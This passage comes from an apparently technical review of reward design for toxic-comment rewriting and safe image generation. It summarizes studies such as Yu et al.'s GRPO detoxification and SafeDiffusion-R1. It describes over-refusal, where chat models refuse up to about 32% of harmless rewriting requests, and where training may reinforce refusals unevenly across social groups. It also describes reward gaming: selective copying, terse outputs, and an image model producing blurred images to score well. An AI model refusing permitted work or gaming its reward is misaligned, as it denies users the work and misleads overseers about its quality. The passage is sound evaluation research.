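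A policy could also combine the shortcuts by copying harmless comments and refusing to rewrite abusive ones. Suppose 90 of 100 comments are harmless and copying them scores 0.975 each at equal weights. If the policy refuses the other 10, scoring 0.55 each, it averages 0.93. If it rewrites them well instead, it averages 0.96. The difference is small enough to overlook, even though the first policy never rewrites an abusive comment, which is the system's purpose. Developers should therefore report results on abusive comments separately.

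When an input mixes harmful and harmless text, a policy can copy selectively. If asked to summarize a discussion in which one person threatens another, it could copy only the polite messages. Every sentence in the summary would be supported and harmless, but the reader would not learn about the threat.

Brevity is harder to prevent because very short responses can score well on both harmlessness and faithfulness, as with the four-token summaries described earlier. Multiplying the two scores or taking the lower one would still give an answer such as "A song was released." nearly full marks, since those rules help only when at least one score is low. A developer would need to measure something else, such as whether the response answers the question or covers the source's main points.

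## Evidence from rewriting toxic text and generating safe images

Systems that rewrite toxic comments score each output for both harmlessness and faithfulness, so they give the most direct evidence of how a trained policy trades one for the other. Image generators that must avoid unsafe pictures face a similar problem, except that the output has to be faithful to a text prompt instead of a comment.

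### A model trained to rewrite toxic comments

Yu and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on ParaDetox, a public dataset of about 11,000 toxic sentences, each with a non-toxic version written by a person. They first used supervised fine-tuning on a random fifth of the training pairs. From these 2,186 pairs they dropped 175 in which the two sentences had a similarity below 0.5, a sign that the human rewrite had drifted from the original. They then used GRPO on all the toxic sentences in the training set, without the human rewrites. The reward was λ·(probability non-toxic) + similarity, with λ = 5, which corresponds to w = 0.83.

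The test covered 671 other sentences and used different models from the ones that supplied the reward. One classifier, trained on a separate set of online comments, gave each output a pass or fail for toxicity, and another did the same for grammar, which the paper calls fluency. A different encoder measured similarity to the input. The joint score in the last column combines all three. DetoxLLM, YOPO and the ParaDetox model are earlier rewriting systems.

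| System | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
| YOPO | 82.27 | 89.40 | 87.03 | 62.56 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.38 | 59.15 | 97.62 | 54.70 |
| ParaDetox model | 90.31 | 85.77 | 88.97 | 67.83 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all pairs | 86.14 | 83.12 | 93.14 | 65.36 |
| Llama, fine-tuning then GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
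| Qwen, fine-tuned on all pairs | 90.31 | 83.05 | 90.16 | 66.94 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning then GRPO | 93.74 | 83.93 | 87.33 | 68.26 |

The earlier systems show the expected trade-off. DetoxLLM removes nearly all the toxicity but loses much of the original, while YOPO stays close to the original but leaves more toxicity. GRPO largely avoided this trade-off. Compared with fine-tuning on every human rewrite, it raised Llama's non-toxic rate by almost ten points and lowered similarity by less than one point. For Qwen, it raised both scores. Fluency, which was not part of the reward, fell for both models.

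The improvement carried over only partly to other data. On a test set built for DetoxLLM, which includes web addresses, usernames and emojis, the trained Llama model's non-toxic rate was 71.02%, compared with 64.49% after fine-tuning alone. Yu and colleagues also report that their models handle implicit toxicity poorly, because the training data contains few examples of it.

### Changing the weight on harmlessness

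Yu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with four values of λ.

| λ | Equivalent w | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 92.85 | 84.54 | 85.54 | 67.23 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 94.34 | 83.99 | 85.54 | 67.52 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 95.23 | 82.62 | 85.84 | 67.26 |

From λ = 1 to λ = 5, the non-toxic rate rose by about three points and similarity fell by about two. We would expect a weighted sum to produce such a small response to a fivefold change in the weight when the policy can already write good rewrites. In the library example, the good rewrite has the highest reward for every w between 0.19 and 0.875, and all four settings lie in that range or at its upper end.

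At λ = 7 the trend reversed slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that the classifier in the reward is more lenient than the one in the test. Putting more weight on harmlessness cannot remove toxicity that the reward classifier doesn't detect. Suppose two rewrites differ in a subtle insult that only the test classifier detects. If the reward classifier gives both 0.98, their harmlessness terms are equal at any λ, so the rewrite more similar to the original gets the higher reward, and that is probably the one that kept the insult.

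This explains why the non-toxic rate would stop rising, but not why it would fall. The fall may be due to chance, since the difference between 95.98% and 95.23% is five sentences out of 671, and the paper gives only one result per setting. Another of its comparisons suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. When Yu and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold for the fine-tuning data from 0.5 to 0.4, they added only 83 pairs to the existing 2,011, yet the joint score dropped from 69.61 to 64.53. They attribute the drop to the extra noisy pairs, but chance could account for some of it.

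The same doubt applies to the best joint score, which came from λ = 5. The other three values of λ scored between 67.2 and 67.6, slightly below the ParaDetox model's 67.83. Most of the advantage at λ = 5 comes from fluency, which was about three points higher than in the other runs, although nothing in the reward encouraged it. The sweep also used the test sentences, so the headline model was the best of four on the same sentences used to report its score. A cautious conclusion is that GRPO matched the best earlier system on the joint score and may have beaten it.

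### What the joint score rewards

The joint score, J, is the average over all test sentences of

(non-toxic: 0 or 1) × (similarity) × (fluent: 0 or 1)

An output scores zero if it fails either test, so a copied insult scores zero if the classifier detects it. A product of scores like this can also serve as a training reward, but here it is used only to evaluate the finished models.

The trained Llama model had a higher joint score than the human rewrites, 69.61 against 65.36, because it changed less of the input. Its rates of non-toxic and fluent outputs were almost the same as theirs, but its similarity score was higher, 82.39 against 77.33. Both the joint scores and the similarity scores differ by a factor of 1.065, so similarity accounts for nearly the whole difference.

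That could be a real improvement, because human rewriters sometimes drop content, which is why Yu and colleagues filtered the fine-tuning pairs. One sample rewrite in their few-shot prompt reduces a pointed comparison about whom the Catholic church welcomes to "The church is full of unrighteous people". A model that kept the comparison and removed the abuse would deserve a higher score.

But J also favours light editing. Once an output passes the toxicity test, removing the remaining hostility does not itself raise J, and any further change to the wording tends to lower similarity. A system with YOPO's similarity of 89.40 could match the human rewrites' J score at the same fluency with a non-toxic rate of only about 83%.

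Two other results support the same conclusion. The ParaDetox model, the fine-tuned Qwen model and the small BART model learned only by imitating human rewrites, yet all three scored higher on J than the human rewrites did. Imitation is unlikely to make a model better than people at the task, though it might average out some individual lapses. On the DetoxLLM test set, the trained Llama model scored 51.34 even though 29% of its outputs were still toxic. The reference rewrites, written by ChatGPT, were 97.13% non-toxic but scored only 42.97 because their similarity to the input was 44.93.

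The comparison with people shows that the model's rewrites stay closer to the original than human rewrites do at the same measured toxicity. It does not show whether readers would prefer the model's rewrites, because Yu and colleagues did not ask any readers.

### Checking the metrics against people

In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) compared automatic metrics with human ratings of 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems in nine languages. Native speakers judged whether each rewrite was fluent, whether it kept the meaning, and whether it or the original was more toxic. The researchers then measured how closely each metric's ranking of the rewrites matched the raters' ranking.

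In every language, an older joint score, also a product of three numbers, correlated less with the raters' combined judgment than two newer versions did. This is a reason for caution about J but not a direct test of it, because where J has a grammar check, the older score measures how many short character sequences a rewrite shares with a human reference. That measure had almost no correlation with rated fluency in five languages, including English, so some of the older score's poor performance comes from a component that Yu and colleagues did not use.

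Plain similarity to the input agreed best with raters' judgments of meaning in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. This was unexpected, because Protasov and colleagues had designed a score that also compares the rewrite with a human reference, reasoning that a good rewrite may need very different wording. They suspect that the raters themselves preferred rewrites that closely followed the source. If so, the agreement doesn't settle whether closeness is a good measure of meaning, since the raters and the metric could share the same bias.

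A toxicity score that compares each rewrite with its input and a human reference agreed with the raters better than the classifier's probability alone in every language except English. The score is zero if the classifier rates the rewrite as more toxic than the input, and one if it rates the rewrite as at least as neutral as the reference.

In a 2025 shared task on rewriting toxic sentences in 15 languages, the top system lost its lead when the evaluator changed. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes that system, which was built on Gemma-3-12B and came first on the automatic joint score, both for the nine languages with human training pairs and for the six without. It optimized the metric directly, choosing its final outputs by generating three candidates and keeping the one with the highest joint score. The organizers later rescored every entry with a language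 model trained on human comparisons. Human rewrites then came first in both groups, with 0.820 and 0.828, and the Gemma system came third, with 0.798 and 0.720.

In English, the new judge still scored the Gemma system above the human rewrites, 0.871 to 0.846. But the averages are at least a reason to doubt that a system that beats people on a product of automatic scores also rewrites better than they do.

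In Amharic and Tatar, only deleting words on a list of known insults scored higher on the automatic measure than the Gemma system did. The system was weak in Amharic, where about 30% of the outputs that Dang and D'Elia sampled were ungrammatical or meaningless. In French and Italian, the system sometimes replaced a strong insult with the word for "idiot", which keeps the sentence similar to the original but still demeans the target.

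### Light edits or full rewrites

In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) asked people directly how much a system should change a toxic sentence. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote 60 toxic sentences in two ways. The guided prompt marked the harmful words and told the model to change only those, while the unguided prompt let it rewrite the whole sentence. Then 31 annotators each compared all 60 pairs without knowing which version was which.

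The unguided rewrite got the most votes for 39 sentences and the guided one for 15, with no clear winner for the other six. The result depended heavily on how toxic the sentence was. The guided rewrite won 14 of the 30 sentences that Park had classed as strongly toxic, and the unguided one won 13. The unguided rewrite won 26 of the 30 classed as mild, and the guided one won 1.

Annotators who chose an unguided rewrite most often said that the guided one had left too much harm in place. In one case, the guided edit removed a swear word but kept "You're a waste of space." Those who chose a guided rewrite most often said that the unguided one had changed too much, for example by turning an accusation of lying into a polite suggestion of a misunderstanding.

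A light edit can also fail to preserve meaning. One sentence called a comment dumb and told the writer to think before speaking. The guided version replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful", which reversed the criticism but kept nearly every word, so a similarity score would barely drop.

Park then scored 30 of the pairs automatically, with λ·(reduction in toxicity) + (1 − λ)·(similarity). The winner depended on the weight.

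| Weight λ on toxicity reduction | Pairs won by the guided version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% |
| 0.2 | 70.0% |
| 0.4 | 43.3% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0.6 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 23.3% |

On average, the guided version scored 0.049 higher on similarity and 0.103 lower on toxicity reduction, so the unguided version has the higher average score when λ, the weight on toxicity reduction, is above about 0.32. Equal weights therefore favour full rewrites, because the two versions differ more on toxicity than on similarity. At some weights, the unguided version gets the higher automatic score about as often as people preferred it, but that doesn't make those weights right. In a larger automatic test with 300 sentences and five models, the score showed no consistent difference between the dataset's own two labels, hate speech and offensive language. The score can therefore match people's overall preference without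 reflecting the distinctions they make.

Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared the same 60 pairs as the human annotators and also preferred the unguided version overall. On pairs where both the model and the annotators had a clear preference, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 69%. Two judges who each usually chose the unguided version would agree about that often by chance. Neither model reproduced the difference between strong and mild sentences.

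The study is small, one model produced all the outputs that people rated, and nobody independently checked the division into strong and mild. The two prompts differed in their instructions as well as in the marked words. Even so, people often preferred the rewrite that moved further from the input, and a policy trained with a high weight on similarity would learn to avoid such rewrites.

### Refusing to rewrite

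A chat model's safety training can make it refuse a harmless request to clean up an abusive comment because the comment itself is abusive. Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 test sentences (32%), even with five worked examples in its prompt.

They counted each refusal as a failure to detoxify. Llama attempted 458 rewrites and 445 of them passed the toxicity test, but its non-toxic rate was only 66.32% because the rate included refusals. A classifier would probably call the refusals non-toxic, and counting them that way would have raised the rate to 98%, higher than any other system in the table and higher than the human rewrites.

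Reinforcement learning with GRPO on the original chat model, without any fine-tuning first, left 99 refusals out of 671, compared with 278 when the untrained model had no examples. Some refusals may have remained because a policy that can produce only a clumsy rewrite still gets a higher reward for refusing. In the library example, the weighted sum at λ = 5 is 0.85 for refusing and 0.50 for the clumsy rewrite. Yu and colleagues report no refusals for the models that were fine-tuned first, presumably because those models had almost stopped refusing before GRPO could reinforce it.

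Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, measured refusals in nine chat models on three English datasets. Their count includes outputs that rewrote the text but added moral advice, so it is broader than Yu and colleagues'. The rates ran from about 3% to 32%:

| Dataset | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2.7% (Qwen3-30B) | 16.9% (Mistral) |
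| ParaDetox | 3.7% (Mixtral) | 20.1% (Gemma-3-27B) |
| HateXplain | not stated | 32.5% (Mixtral) |

Mixtral refused least on ParaDetox and most on HateXplain, so testing a model on a single dataset can be misleading. Im and colleagues suggest that HateXplain causes more refusals because it names many more social groups. Swearing seems to matter less, since only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain sentences contained a swear word. Refused sentences tended to be more toxic than their dataset's average.

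To find out which categories the refusals affected most, the researchers divided each category's share of refused sentences by its share of all sentences. A ratio above 1 means the models refused sentences about that category more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. It was between 1.16 and 1.30 for socioeconomic class, culture, sexual orientation and race, and 0.81 for gender and sex. In French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, political ideology was the most affected category.

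These ratios don't separate the effect of naming a group from the effect of how toxic the sentences about it are. Another language model assigned the refusal and group labels, and on a sample of the refusal labels it agreed moderately to strongly with people. The nine models are all older, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3, so current models may refuse less.

Training could make the uneven refusal rates more uneven. If a policy refuses 32% of the time on one kind of comment, about 79% of GRPO groups of four will include a refusal that the update can reinforce, compared with about 11% if it refuses 3% of the time. A rewriting system could then learn to clean up insults about people's appearance while refusing to rewrite insults about their religion. This difference would not be visible in its average scores, so developers would need to report refusals for each target group.

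### Steering an image generator's reward

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. The usual faithfulness score comes from CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in the same space. The cosine between an image's vector and a prompt's vector measures how well the image matches the prompt. This score conflicts with safety more directly than the similarity score does in text rewriting. An insulting comment often has a point that a polite rewrite can keep, but when a prompt asks for a nude picture, a closer match makes the image less safe.

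Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, handle this conflict by changing what the image has to match. Their reward does not use a separate classifier for unsafe images. They encode a few phrases such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" and a few describing explicit content, then subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a vector v that points from unsafe towards safe. If a prompt's vector t has a negative cosine with v, training treats the prompt as unsafe and scores the image vector x with

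r = x · (t + α·v) / ‖t + α·v‖

with α = 0.5. Other prompts get the ordinary match, x · t.

Suppose an unsafe prompt has a cosine of −0.20 with v. The shifted target has a cosine of 0.29 with v, and still has a cosine of 0.88 with the original prompt. The image therefore has to show much the same scene in a safer form. Multiplying out the formula also shows that the reward is a weighted sum in disguise. For a given prompt the denominator is constant, and GRPO cancels it, which leaves

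x · t + α·(x · v)

The first term is faithfulness to the prompt and the second is a harmlessness score. With α = 0.5, the equivalent weight w is 1/3.

Kumar and colleagues used this reward to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open image model, on about 1,900 prompts involving nudity and 7,100 ordinary ones describing arrangements of objects. They tested it on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, using two detectors that had not supplied the reward. NudeNet counts exposed body parts, and Q16 detects a wider range of harmful content.

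The number of NudeNet detections fell from 646 to 31, and the share of images that Q16 flagged fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. The paper's summary pairs the 18.07% with a lower count of 15, which comes from a different model. That model's reward was defined using only unsafe phrases, and Q16 flagged 33.43% of its images. It avoided nudity better than the first model but was much worse at avoiding violence, self-harm and other harms that the training prompts did not cover.

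The fidelity results depend on the measure. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right colours and positions, accuracy rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. The ordinary training prompts resemble GenEval's, but accuracy still reached 44.12% without them. Average CLIP similarity hardly changed, from 0.313 to 0.311. FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, worsened from 37.35 to 52.28 (lower is better). Kumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to training on synthetic images, and regard the change as a sign of a shift in style more than a loss of quality.

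### When images match no prompt

Kumar and colleagues also tried simpler rewards, one of which led to clear gaming. The table shows results on prompts involving nudity, with unsafe scores from NudeNet.

| Reward | Unsafe score | CLIP match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| Match safe prompts and avoid unsafe ones | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
| Avoid unsafe prompts only | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
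| Shifted target | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

The third reward was the CLIP match multiplied by −1, applied only to unsafe prompts. The model could raise it by producing any image that didn't match the prompt, and it learned to produce blurred, structureless images that matched no text. This resembles a chat model that refuses everything, except that harmless prompts get ruined pictures instead of refusals. The shifted target avoided this collapse and also achieved a better harmlessness score.

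GenEval accuracy fell to 10.8% when Kumar and colleagues defined the safe direction with a larger and more varied set of phrases. Phrases like "a cheerful, friendly photo" describe a style as well as an absence of harm, so the model may have learned to produce generic, pleasant pictures, though they didn't test that explanation.

Prompt-matching scores also have weaknesses. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each image reward can be gamed because it captures only one aspect of quality, such as beauty or agreement with the prompt. The results for the shifted target fit this warning, though only mildly. CLIP similarity did not change, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed that GenEval improved and FID worsened.

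### Intervening while the image forms

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, pair a score for how unsafe an image is with a score for how well it matches the prompt. They leave the image generator unchanged and train a small controller to act at intervals while the image forms, for example after every five steps in a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each time, the controller chooses a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to suppress the unsafe part of the generator's next step.

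The controller earns two kinds of reward. After each intervention it receives

a·(fall in unsafe score) − b·(size of intervention)² − c·(distance from the unmodified image)

and at the end it receives

d·(aesthetic score) − e·(unsafe score) + g·(CLIP match with the prompt)

where the letters are fixed weights, except that a grows as the image nears completion. The unsafe score is a weighted average of NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool. During training, a small network estimates it from the unfinished image so that the detectors don't have to run at every step.

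The training set had 1,400 unsafe prompts from I2P and 1,400 ordinary captions. On other I2P prompts, the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 41% to 21%. FID worsened from 14.43 to 15.76, and the CLIP match fell from 0.33 to 0.30. SAFREE, a method that needs no training, also reached 21%, but with a worse FID of 17.12 and a CLIP match of 0.29. For ordinary unsafe prompts, the trained method's advantage over SAFREE was mainly in fidelity.

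Han and Lee removed each kind of reward in turn to find out what it contributed.

| Reward | Unsafe images | FID | CLIP match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 19% | 15.76 | 0.31 |
| Without the final reward | 22% | 18.43 | 0.27 |
| Without the step rewards | 31% | 15.92 | 0.29 |

Without the final reward, the controller still made images nearly as safe, but they matched their prompts less well and looked less like real photographs. The penalty for moving away from the unmodified image was still in place, so that penalty alone was not enough to protect fidelity. Without the step rewards, the controller had to learn from a single score at the end which of its interventions had helped, and it left many more images unsafe. The full method's figure is 21% in the paper's main comparison instead of 19%, so the three-point safety difference between the first two rows is too small to mean much.

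The safety percentages come from the same two detectors that supplied the reward, so Han and Lee also ran a comparison with Q16, which was not used in training.
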